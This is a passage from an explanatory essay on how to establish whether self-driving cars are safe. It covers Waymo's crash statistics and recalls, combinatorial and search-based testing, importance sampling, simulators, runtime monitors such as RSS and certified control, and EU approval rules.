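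Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, which makes it less independent than the IIHS study.

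### Companies that do not publish their mileage

Most other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, but had no suitable mileage to divide them by.

Jang compared the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, without using mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The ratio was similar when Jang left out the company with the most crashes, but the range was then very wide, from 0 to 45 per 100.

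Such figures describe what kinds of crashes the cars have, and a company could have a favourable mix and still have too many crashes. The figures also rely partly on the companies' own descriptions. When Jang had a language model read these descriptions, it recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues used similar descriptions, so their figure for how often Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front may be somewhat too low.

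The evidence for Waymo's safety does not transfer to its competitors. A different network, with different sensors and training, needs evidence from its own driving. IIHS president David Harkey was similarly careful in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### What the miles settle, and fatal crashes

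Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles on ordinary streets in its five areas to show that both injury crashes and airbag crashes are much rarer than with average human drivers. The reduction is about 80%, and no plausible error in the benchmark could account for all of it. The miles are very probably also enough to show that serious-injury crashes are much rarer in all areas combined.

Waymo's miles do not yet settle the comparison with human drivers in every city. In Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about two crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 8.6 million miles that Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo's cars had none. Average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none over the same distance. On motorways, where traffic is faster, Waymo still has too few miles for a comparison.

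Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes alone, and it publishes no separate figure for them. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the usual national figure partly because it counts every vehicle in the crash. Over 271 million miles, drivers with that rate would be in about six fatal crashes, and a fleet would need to be in no more than one to be significantly better. Waymo has had three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so the number of fatal ones could be low enough to meet that threshold or too high.

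The 300 million miles that once seemed impossible are therefore nearly complete. Driving that far with almost no deaths can show only that a fleet is probably no worse than human drivers at avoiding them. Measuring how much better it is would take billions more miles.

### Recalls that a good average would not predict

Software can have a low crash rate and still have a fault that recurs whenever a particular situation does. The collisions with the towed pickup led Waymo to recall the software on 444 vehicles in February 2024. In May 2025 it recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles because it could let them run into gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's cars had hit such barriers at least 16 times between 2022 and late 2024, at low speed and without injuring anyone. These collisions are evidence of a single recurring flaw, but 16 collisions in tens of millions of miles barely change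 the average crash rate, and none of them would appear in a table of injuries.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district had reported about 20 cases that school year, some after Waymo had changed the software. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem until a car hit a child, because driving past a stopped bus counts as a crash only if the car hits something.

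A much rarer fault had more serious consequences at Cruise. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and ended its driverless service. The company estimated that, without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A developer who drove 10 million miles looking for faults would have had a 37% to 90% chance of never encountering this one.

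## How tests are chosen when most situations cannot be tried

A developer could have set up a situation like Cruise's on a test track in a morning, with a dummy lying in front of the car, instead of waiting ten million miles for it to happen in traffic. But she would have had to pick it out from an enormous number of other situations. Engineers have several ways of choosing tests, and the third premise of the argument from complexity depends on how well the chosen tests can represent the situations that are not tested.

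### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose a test track can vary three things: whether the road is wet, whether it is dark, and whether a pedestrian crosses. Trying every combination takes eight runs, but four are enough to include every pair of settings:

| Run | Road | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Yes |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Yes |
| 4 | Wet | Night | No |

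For any two of the three conditions, the four runs include all four possible combinations. Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array of strength two, where strength is the number of conditions covered together. Run 3 reveals the fault if the car brakes too late for pedestrians on wet roads, but all four runs miss it if this happens only on wet roads at night.

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions, because a single run with ten conditions covers 45 pairs. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) quotes an exact formula for the fewest tests that cover every pair when each condition has two settings. By this formula, ten conditions need 6 tests and 126 conditions need 10.

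A probability argument shows why the number grows so slowly. Suppose a computer picks every setting by tossing a coin. A given pair of settings, such as "wet" and "night", has a one in four chance of appearing in each test, so the chance that *N* tests all miss it is (3/4)<sup>*N*</sup>. Ten conditions have 180 such pairs, so on average 180 × (3/4)<sup>*N*</sup> are missing. With 19 tests, this average falls below 1. Since the number of missing pairs is a whole number, some set of 19 tests must miss none.

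With 20 conditions there are 760 pairs, and the same argument gives 24 tests. With 40 conditions there are 3,120 pairs, and it gives 28 tests. Doubling the number of conditions roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but each extra test covers about a quarter of the pairs not yet tested, so about five more tests are enough. The number of tests therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of conditions.

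Higher strengths are much more expensive. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the number of tests as roughly proportional to

*v*<sup>*t*</sup> × log *n*

for *n* conditions with *v* settings each and strength *t*. Even so, the saving can be enormous. Running every scenario with twenty parameters at ten levels each would take a thousand machines more than three billion years, at one second per scenario. By the coin-tossing argument, about 24 million scenarios can cover every combination of any six of those parameters, and the same machines could run them in about seven hours.

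### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

NIST's case for this kind of testing rests on records of software failures. Kuhn and colleagues report how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure:

| Software | One condition | At most two | At most three | At most four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
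| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |

*Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that no failure NIST or other researchers had found involved more than six interacting variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", although it adds that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

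These records contain only failures that somebody noticed. A failure that needs eight unusual conditions at once would rarely happen, so the records would probably miss it. The guide also suggests that as developers fix the simpler failures, those that remain may involve more conditions.

It is also unclear whether neural networks fail in the same way. Ordinary software may fail this way because programmers write simple conditions. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on at most three. A driving network has no such statements, and a unit in its first layer may add up thousands of pixel values.

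Covering combinations of pixels would be pointless. Sarkar and Colbourn quote a formula by which 17 images can include every combination of dark and bright for any two of the 7,056 numbers in a small colour image. These images would look like static, so sensible responses to them would be no reason to trust a car. The method is useful only if engineers describe scenes by conditions that affect driving, and they have no complete list of these conditions.

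When engineers do use such conditions, the evidence is mixed. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to the combination of a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Tests covering every pair of conditions could easily have missed that combination. The same page quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which tests covering every combination of values for any three parameters found all the types of fault in the automated driving systems they tested, while random tests and guided searches did not always find them all.

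In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested AI models that answer questions about photographs. They damaged each photograph in five ways, such as blurring, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four levels of severity. They ran all 400 combinations for each question, then looked at the questions that a model still answered correctly after any single change but got wrong after at least one combination.

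For the models Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, 25 tests that covered every pair of settings found only 53% and 57% of these questions. Starting with the most severe damage found 65% and 68%. Starting with combinations that had often caused failures on other photographs found about 81% when those failures came from the same model, and 80% when they came from other models. These models do not drive cars, but the result suggests that records of earlier failures can be a better guide to choosing tests than covering the settings evenly.

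*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for average accuracy. If three kinds of image damage leave a network 90%, 80% and 70% accurate separately, and their effects are independent, the network should be about 50% accurate with all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). The effects may not be independent, so the researchers trained a second model on tests with one or two kinds of damage and used it to predict accuracy with three or four. Its overall error was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network. An engineer could use such a prediction to decide whether a car should drive in fog at dusk, but not to identify which pedestrians the car will miss.

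### Coverage inside the network

Software engineers also judge a set of tests by how much of the program's code it runs. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, explain that ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics and software, requires this measure, which does not suit neural networks. A network typically runs the same lines of code for every image, so a single test would run nearly all of its code.

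In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test switches on. Their program, DeepXplore, looked for images that switched on unused units and also made several networks disagree. Disagreement was a sign that at least one network was wrong, so nobody had to work out the right answer for each image.

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) applied the measure to driving networks, using altered road images. In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) compared DeepTest's images with images that combined pairs of alterations. In the part of one steering network that they measured, a single unaltered image activated between 6% and 22% of the 1,427 units. Adding the images with paired alterations more than doubled this coverage for 16 of 19 starting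 images, and usually activated more units than the same number of DeepTest images did. They counted active units and not steering mistakes, so the results do not show which images were better at finding faults.

The toy braking controller shows that full neuron coverage can leave behaviour untested. A single test at 15 metres and 20 metres per second activates both of its units, so neuron coverage is 100%. An engineer who stopped there would not see how gently the controller brakes when it approaches an obstacle slowly.

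Results from real networks also give reason to doubt neuron coverage. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), it is easy to find a set of tests that covers every unit of a network, even when trivial changes to an image can still fool that network. Wan and Wang cite a later evaluation in which tests with higher neuron coverage did not reliably find more defects. NIST, on a page updated in June 2026, considers it "far from clear" that neuron coverage has much to do with safety.

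A stricter measure could count combinations of units. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a program that keeps a table of the combinations covered so far and creates new inputs to produce the missing ones. Counting combinations would distinguish the toy controller's four activation patterns, but a large network has far too many patterns to cover. Two inputs with the same pattern may also require very different braking.

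### Searching for a crash

Another approach uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next. The search program might score a run by the smallest gap between the car and anything else. It keeps the scenarios with the smallest gaps, changes them slightly and runs them again. *ComOpT* (2021) combines such a search with combination testing. The program takes a scenario, picks a possible collision point and sends another vehicle towards that point. It then varies the vehicle's starting distance to find one that leads to a crash.

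A search aimed only at causing crashes may produce useless ones. If developers train a simulated driver by rewarding every collision, it may learn to swerve head-on into the car being tested, a crash no driver could avoid. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced for aircraft collision avoidance in 2015, instead searches for the most likely failure. At each step the program chooses how the other aircraft or the surroundings behave, and less likely choices carry a larger penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the choice's probability, so adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

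In a driving version, suppose one crash happens only if three drivers each do something with a 1% chance. Each action has a penalty of 4.6, for a total of 13.8. Another crash happens if one driver brakes in a way that has a 0.1% chance, for a penalty of 6.9. The search ranks the second crash higher because it is a thousand times more likely, and engineers would probably want to repair that fault first.

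The number of crashes a search finds is a poor measure of its success. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared its own search program with an earlier one, AV-Fuzzer, and both found roughly 300 collisions. AV-Fuzzer's collisions came in groups, each descended from a single earlier scenario and containing only one type of collision. The newer program found a much wider variety. A developer using AV-Fuzzer might therefore get hundreds of examples of a few faults.

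The score can also steer a search away from some faults. The gap to a car ahead shrinks gradually before a collision, so the program can use it to measure how close a test comes to a crash. But a car that drives past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's did, may keep a comfortable gap. Someone has to add the traffic rule to the score for the search to find that fault.

Most searches also test only one self-driving car at a time. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and two earlier programs put several in the same simulation to find collisions that tests with a single car would miss. This matters more as fleets grow, since two cars with the same software might each wait for the other or both set off at once.

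### Making dangerous events more common

A search can find crashes but cannot show how often they would happen in ordinary traffic. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency from tests in which dangerous events are unusually common.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 1,000, and the car crashes in 1% of those cases, or once per 100,000 trips. If an engineer simulates 100,000 ordinary trips, she can expect 100 cut-ins and one crash, which is too few for a good estimate. If she makes cut-ins ten times as common, she can expect 1,000 cut-ins and ten crashes in the same number of trips. She then counts each crash as a tenth of a crash, because cut-ins were ten times too common. The expected total is still one crash per 100,000 trips, but the random error falls from about 100% to about 32%. She would need ten times as many ordinary trips to get the same precision.

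In general, each crash counts by the weight

weight = probability of the events in real traffic ÷ their probability in the test

When a crash needs several rare events in a row, the reductions in testing multiply. If it needs three such events and the engineer makes each ten times as common, the crash happens 1,000 times as often and each crash gets a weight of 1/1,000.

The same formula shows how the method can fail. Suppose the car also crashes when a cyclist swerves, and the engineer has made swerves ten times rarer than in real traffic to leave room for cut-ins. Each of those crashes would count as ten, but a short test would probably contain none. The estimate would then be too low, and she could not tell this from the results. She also has to know how common each event is in real traffic. If drivers cut in twice as often as in her traffic model, the true rate of these crashes is twice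 her estimate, and running more simulations will not correct the error.

The best-known application to driving is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which Feng, Sun and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. These drivers learn almost nothing from the uneventful moments that make up nearly all ordinary driving, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car among virtual vehicles on highway and urban test tracks. They reported that the method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

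At that rate, the 300 million miles needed to test for fatal crashes would shrink to between 3,000 and 300,000. But the acceleration applies only to crashes that the simulated traffic can cause. A simulation without chains, for example, would not help engineers find out how often a car hits a chain across a driveway. Virtual vehicles also do not appear in an ordinary camera's images, so unless engineers insert them, the test gives little evidence of whether the car would have seen them.

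### Simulated roads and real ones

Most of these methods need far more runs than a test track can provide, so their results depend on the simulator. The simulator's collision detector can also be wrong, and *ICSFuzz* (2024) is a program that looks for faults in these detectors. If a detector misses a collision, the run may count as a success, and a search program may move away from the scenario it was meant to find.

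The difference between simulated and real sensor data is harder to measure. Two images that look alike to a person may affect a network differently, as Ghalan and colleagues found with fog. Comparing the network's commands on matching real and simulated images is therefore more informative than comparing the images directly. Since small differences can build up in a closed loop, engineers can also drive the same scenario on a track and in the simulator and compare the paths.

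An overall agreement figure can be misleading here too. Suppose engineers run 100 scenarios both in simulation and with a real car, and the real car fails in two while the simulated car fails in none. The simulator gave the right result in 98% of scenarios but missed every failure. To learn how well it predicts failures, the engineers need many scenarios in which the real car fails, which are the hardest to find.

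A generative world model is a network trained on driving recordings to predict what a car's sensors will receive next, given the car's commands. Developers can use it to simulate driving without building streets and vehicles by hand. The simulation can include details that nobody thought to model, and unlike a recording, it can respond to what the car does.

But a world model is also learned, and can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. It might generate a convincing cyclist who stops faster than any bicycle can, and a planner tested on such cyclists would look safer than it is. Guan and colleagues distinguish the ability to generate a realistic scene from the ability to help a car choose a safe path, and list validating world models as an open problem. If the driving network and the world model were trained on the same recordings, they may share gaps. A world model trained on few examples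 of overturned lorries may seldom generate one, and may render it badly when it does.

### When a test finds nothing

A crash in a faithful simulation proves that the car can crash, but a thousand runs without one may mean either that the car is safe or that the tests left out the situations in which it would crash.

Covering arrays include every combination of conditions up to a given strength, but each combination may appear only once. The pedestrian on the wet road in run 3 was one person in one coat, crossing at one speed. The car might stop for her and still hit the next pedestrian on a wet road, even though the array has covered that combination. More runs with different pedestrians would help, but they would still be a sample. Proofs can fill the gaps between tests only for the limited changes that engineers know how to specify.

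Testers can rarely count the failures that remain after a system passes its tests, but Wan and Wang could because they had run all 400 combinations. Qwen2.5-VL still failed at least one other combination on 14% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form, after each change on its own and after the 25 most severe combinations. The figure for Qwen3-VL was 11%. When the questions had passed a set of 100 combined tests instead of those 25, the figures were 8% and 7%. Yet the average result would have looked excellent, because fewer than 0.6% of all combined tests failed on questions that had passed the single changes.

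Nobody can run every possible street scene to check how many faults a smaller set of tests misses. One alternative is to plant known faults in the system and count how many the tests find. Suppose the tests find 16 of 20 planted faults and 40 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the 40 are about 80% of the real faults, and about ten remain. In their 2016 bulletin, Kuhn and colleagues describe a trial on a complex aircraft system in which combination tests found every planted fault.

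The estimate is reliable only if planted and real faults are equally hard to find. A programmer can plant a wrong number in aircraft software, and many real mistakes are similar. To plant a realistic fault in a driving network, an engineer would have to train it to rely on a false cue, and she can only choose cues she has already thought of.

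## Whether a car may be used without full understanding of its control system

Nobody can fully map a large driving network, but keeping one off the road may also lead to deaths. Brad Templeton (2017) illustrated this in *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* with two imaginary self-driving systems that engineers have tested as well as they can. The explainable system has a safety incident every 100,000 miles, and the unexplainable one has an incident every 150,000 miles. Templeton thought it would be "insane" for a law to demand the explainable one.

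### The case for each system

Over 300 million miles, the explainable system would have 3,000 incidents and the unexplainable one 2,000. The law would cause 1,000 extra incidents, but the victims would learn what went wrong.

A reader called Talin replied that people may find an injury or a death easier to bear if they know why it happened, and that a society might accept slightly more crashes to have such explanations. Templeton agreed that safety is not the only reason people want explanations, but objected to deliberately accepting more injuries to feel better about them.

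Talin also argued that engineers can correct a fault faster if they can explain it. This is a stronger reason because it concerns safety, and Templeton had partly granted it. The developer of an unexplainable system can make sure that a particular error does not happen again, but cannot make sure that very similar errors won't happen. After the Humvee swerved, Pomerleau could have trained ALVINN on pictures of that bridge. But if he had not known about the grass, he would have had no reason to expect trouble at a guardrail.

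Better repairs can eventually make up for a worse start. Suppose each system drives 100 million miles a year, and repairs reduce the explainable system's incident rate by 30% a year and the other's by 10%:

| Year | Incidents, explainable | Incidents, unexplainable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 2 | 700 | 600 |
| 3 | 490 | 540 |
| 4 | 343 | 486 |
| 5 | 240 | 437 |
| 6 | 168 | 394 |
| Total | 2,941 | 3,124 |

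The explainable system has fewer incidents each year than the other system from the third year on, but its running total is higher until the sixth. If repairs reduced its incident rate by only 15% a year, it would not have fewer incidents in a year than the other system until the ninth.

The choice therefore depends on how much explanations speed up repairs, and there is little evidence about that. The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body, recommends that AI systems explain how they reach specific decisions. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) states that this "ensures that identified risks do not resurface". Waymo's experience suggests that "ensures" is too strong. Its system produces readable outputs, but reported school bus incidents continued after a software change.

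The totals also don't show who is hurt. Suppose 20% of the explainable system's incidents injure a pedestrian or cyclist, compared with 40% for the unexplainable system. Over 300 million miles, the explainable system would injure 600 pedestrians and cyclists, while the unexplainable system would injure 800 despite having fewer incidents overall. Unlike passengers, these people did not choose the ride and do not benefit from it. ITF therefore wants regulators to consider how risks shift between groups of people, as well as simple comparisons with human drivers.

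Finally, the dilemma depends on both incident rates being known. After a million miles each, the two systems would have about ten incidents and seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After ten million miles each, they would have about 100 and 67, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Templeton's argument therefore applies to a system with a long record, not to a new one that its developer only predicts will be safer.

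### Human drivers cannot be mapped either

Nobody can list what a human driver would do in every situation, yet examiners license new drivers after a road test that usually lasts less than an hour. A rule against using any controller whose behaviour has not been fully mapped would also bar people from driving. For this reason, many people prefer a standard called positive risk balance, which requires a computer driver to be at least as safe as a human one, and ideally safer.

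The comparison with human drivers is a good argument against requiring a controller to be mapped before it can be used. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular car is ready, because driving examiners can assume a lot about the people they test. An examiner who sees a learner stop for one pedestrian can assume that the learner would also stop for a pedestrian in a hat, because she has recognised people since infancy and does not want to hurt them. Koopman's example of a car that has never encountered a hat shows why an examiner cannot assume the same of a network. The network's developer has to provide evidence for things that examiners take for granted in human drivers.

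Another reply is that a whole fleet can share a fault. If each of the 1.3 million vehicles with Tesla's supervised software drove 30 miles a day using it, a fault that appears once in 10 million miles would appear about four times a day. One human driver with the same fault, driving the same distance each day, would show it about once in 900 years. A million drivers who each had a different rare fault would cause as many crashes in total, so shared faults don't necessarily make the average crash rate worse. But they can cause many crashes at once, for example on the first snowy morning of the year. A repair also reaches the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss usually improves only her own driving.

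A software update can also change the behaviour of every car in a fleet overnight, whereas a person who drove well last week will probably drive in much the same way next week. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) say in *Certified Control* that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles, which is too strict if a developer has good checks on each release.

Templeton expects self-driving cars to fail differently from people. Human drivers make small mistakes all the time and usually crash only when two or three coincide. A network might drive flawlessly for months and then swerve at a bridge. A supervisor who has seen no mistakes for months may be less ready to intervene than one who sees small mistakes every day.

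These replies show that a car needs different evidence than a human driver does, but not that its control system must be fully mapped. ITF draws a similar conclusion about the law. Most countries have separate rules for drivers and vehicles, and neither set was written for vehicles that drive themselves.

### Making safety depend on less of the system

Developers can also design a car so that its safety depends on fewer unknowns. One way is to narrow its operational design domain. A car restricted to motorways, for example, rarely has to deal with pedestrians or oncoming traffic. But the developer can't ignore pedestrians altogether, because a driver whose car has broken down may be standing on the hard shoulder. The car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, such as when fog comes down.

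Another way is to add a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks or overrides the network's commands while the car drives. This could help the toy braking controller, which brakes too gently to avoid a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. An engineer could leave the controller as it is and add a monitor that cuts the accelerator and brakes fully as soon as the obstacle is within the stopping distance:

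stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*<sup>2</sup> / (2 × *b*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes take full effect, and *b* is the rate at which full braking slows the car. If the delay is 0.5 seconds and full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. The monitor takes over at about that distance, and the car stops just in time. The calculation doesn't use any of the network's weights, so it would be equally valid for a network with a billion of them.

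A car is also easier to assess at low speeds because its stopping distance is shorter. The formula gives 86 metres at 120 km/h and 8.5 metres at 30 km/h, so a slow shuttle has to detect obstacles reliably over only about a tenth of the distance.

However, the monitor depends on every number that goes into the formula. The table shows what happens at 20 metres per second if one of them is wrong, ignoring any braking by the network:

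| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The car stops just short of the obstacle |
| The obstacle is 30 metres away when the sensors report 35 | The car hits it at 32 km/h |
| The road is wet, and braking is half as strong as assumed | The car hits it at 51 km/h |
| The sensors miss the obstacle | The monitor never brakes |

An engineer can measure the brakes on a test track and assume the worst road surface in the domain, but the distance to an obstacle is harder to establish. If a camera network supplies that distance, the monitor relies on the kind of learned system it was meant to check. The same network may also supply the main controller, and then both will miss any obstacle the network misses.

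### A safe distance from moving traffic

A monitor that assumed every vehicle ahead might stop dead would keep the car absurdly far back in traffic. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a more practical set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another car in the same lane requires a gap of at least

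gap = *v* × *t* + ½ × *a* × *t*<sup>2</sup> + (*v* + *a* × *t*)<sup>2</sup> / (2 × *b*) − *w*<sup>2</sup> / (2 × *B*)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it responds, if it is accelerating at rate *a*. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front covers while braking as hard as it can. The speeds of the two cars are *v* and *w*, and their braking rates are *b* and *B*.

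Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second per second during that time, and can be relied on to brake at 6. The front car might brake at 8. The required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. If the front car might brake at 10, the gap grows to 27 metres.

RSS has similar rules for other situations, and assigns responsibility for avoiding a collision to particular road users. If they all meet their responsibilities, there are no crashes. Real drivers often don't, so a car that follows the rules can still be in a crash that somebody else is responsible for. Someone also has to choose the braking rates used in the rules. Cautious values produce long gaps, which other drivers will fill, while with relaxed values the guarantee holds only if the front car doesn't brake harder than assumed.

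Jackson and colleagues object instead that RSS relies on the car's full perception system to locate vehicles and pedestrians, and that this system is probably too complex to verify. The safety proof therefore assumes that the car perceives the road correctly. They add that the rules run as the last stage of planning rather than in a separate, protected component.

### Checking evidence instead of looking at the road

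Aircraft designers have long used simple controllers to supervise complicated ones. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. Simplex, a general version of this idea, switches to the simple controller when the system reaches the edge of the set of states from which that controller can always recover.

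This works if control is the difficult part, but in a car, perception is usually more complicated and more likely to go wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor for a car needs three conflicting properties. It should be verifiable, meaning simple enough to prove correct, tolerant enough not to brake unnecessarily, and sensitive enough to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions.

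A monitor that is simple enough to verify easily can have trouble with snow. A lidar scanner measures distances with laser beams, and snowflakes reflect some of them. If the monitor brakes when at least 10% of the beams return from nearby, it will miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10%. Lowering the threshold would make it brake for snow. A program that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it would make the monitor much harder to verify. Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based, so that layer may face the same trade-off.

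Jackson and colleagues' solution, called certified control, requires the main controller to justify its proposed action. The controller can use any method, including neural networks, to select lidar points as evidence that the lane is clear. It sends these points and the proposed action to the monitor in a "certificate". The scanner signs each point electronically, so the controller can leave points out but cannot fabricate them.

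The monitor then checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the gaps are at most 10 centimetres, for example, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than that can be within the stopping distance. The remaining points are still close enough together when the controller removes a few scattered snowflakes, but if it wrongly removes a fallen branch, the gap is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

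The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was in the way, and rejected them when the researchers made the controller ignore the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and the software libraries it used. The researchers proved by hand that those 32 lines were correct, and used an automatic solver to check, for up to 100 points, that the three conditions rule out an obstacle.

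The guarantee is real, but it covers only whether the lane is clear, which is one part of safe driving. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and may miss a tall, thin pole. The lane's location also has to be established, and the researchers designed a separate certificate for this but had not yet verified it. A fault in the controller can produce a bad certificate on a clear road and cause an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous in fast traffic.

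Jackson and colleagues also assume that a logical argument can justify the main controller's design, and they contrast this with end-to-end learning. A developer could still pair an end-to-end network with a separate program that selects lidar points, since the braking check does not depend on how the network produced its command. This is harder for a car with only cameras, because a photograph does not directly show that the space ahead is empty.

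### Positions among engineers

Hawke and colleagues at Wayve deny that safety requirements rule out learned driving, and they give three reasons. A car's safety depends on its whole design, of which the network is only one part, and on engineers' checks. Simpler, interpretable methods can provide a backup against specific failures. Developers can also base their safety arguments on a large and changing body of evidence, as in medicine.

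The first two reasons are sound but limited, and certified control is an example of the second. Hawke and colleagues call it an open question how to recheck a learned driver quickly after each change. Their list of unsolved "grand challenges" also includes getting a network to recognise when it is uncertain, so that a simpler system can stop the car, and finding the causes of its failures. Their case therefore shows that learned driving could be made safe enough to use, but it does not establish whether any given car is safe enough yet. Wayve sells learned driving systems, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

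Koopman told IEEE Spectrum that carmakers should have to explain to an independent agency why they believe their systems are safe, including how well their training and test data represent the places where the cars will drive. Companies would not have to publish their algorithms. He noted that in aviation, independent representatives work inside companies under nondisclosure agreements. Although he considers requirements for a learned system difficult to write, he did not conclude that governments should ban learned cars.

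In the same article, Matthieu Roy, a software dependability engineer at France's National Center for Scientific Research, said that "you would never put such [a machine learning] algorithm into a plane" because nobody could prove the system correct. Aviation engineers have since proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but those networks take five numbers as input rather than video.

The contrast with aviation is a good reason to ask for independent checks but a weaker reason to ask for complete proof. Unlike an aircraft, a car can usually stop at the side of the road if something goes wrong. Aviation's failure target is also far stricter than human drivers' rate of fatal crashes. And the Boeing 777's designers dealt with a complicated controller partly by adding a simpler one.

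The Belgian startup Aidoptation avoids the problem by using deterministic models instead of AI to make driving decisions, according to Popa (2026), in *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test*. In July 2026 it announced the EU's first permit to test a fully self-driving car on motorways at 120 km/h. The permit covers 100 km of the E313 and E314. The car is an electric Maserati with lidar, radar and cameras.

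Engineers can read the rules of such a system, trace a bad decision to a particular line and change it, which helps when they have to show that they have repaired a fault. But being able to read a program does not mean that its behaviour has been fully mapped. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 10,000 lines of code took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years to prove correct. Hand-written rules will also produce bad decisions if the account they are given of what is on the road is wrong. Aidoptation has permission to run tests, so it does not yet have a record to compare with those of learned systems.

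### What approval rules and standards require

No major rule or standard requires a developer to map a driving network. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. In the EU, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. It remains in force, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. According to *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), a guide to the rules, the amendment adds a procedure for automated valet parking and begins to lift the limit on the number of vehicles for that use.

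Eriksson identifies three ways in which the regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect. It limits each system to an operational design domain, requires tests of the whole vehicle's behaviour in chosen scenarios instead of an examination of how each component works, and relies more on road tests and on monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. He argues that this turns the public into subjects of an experiment that never quite ends. The description is fair, but every new car design exposes the public to some faults that nobody found beforehand. The important questions are how large the remaining risk is and whether anyone would detect it quickly.

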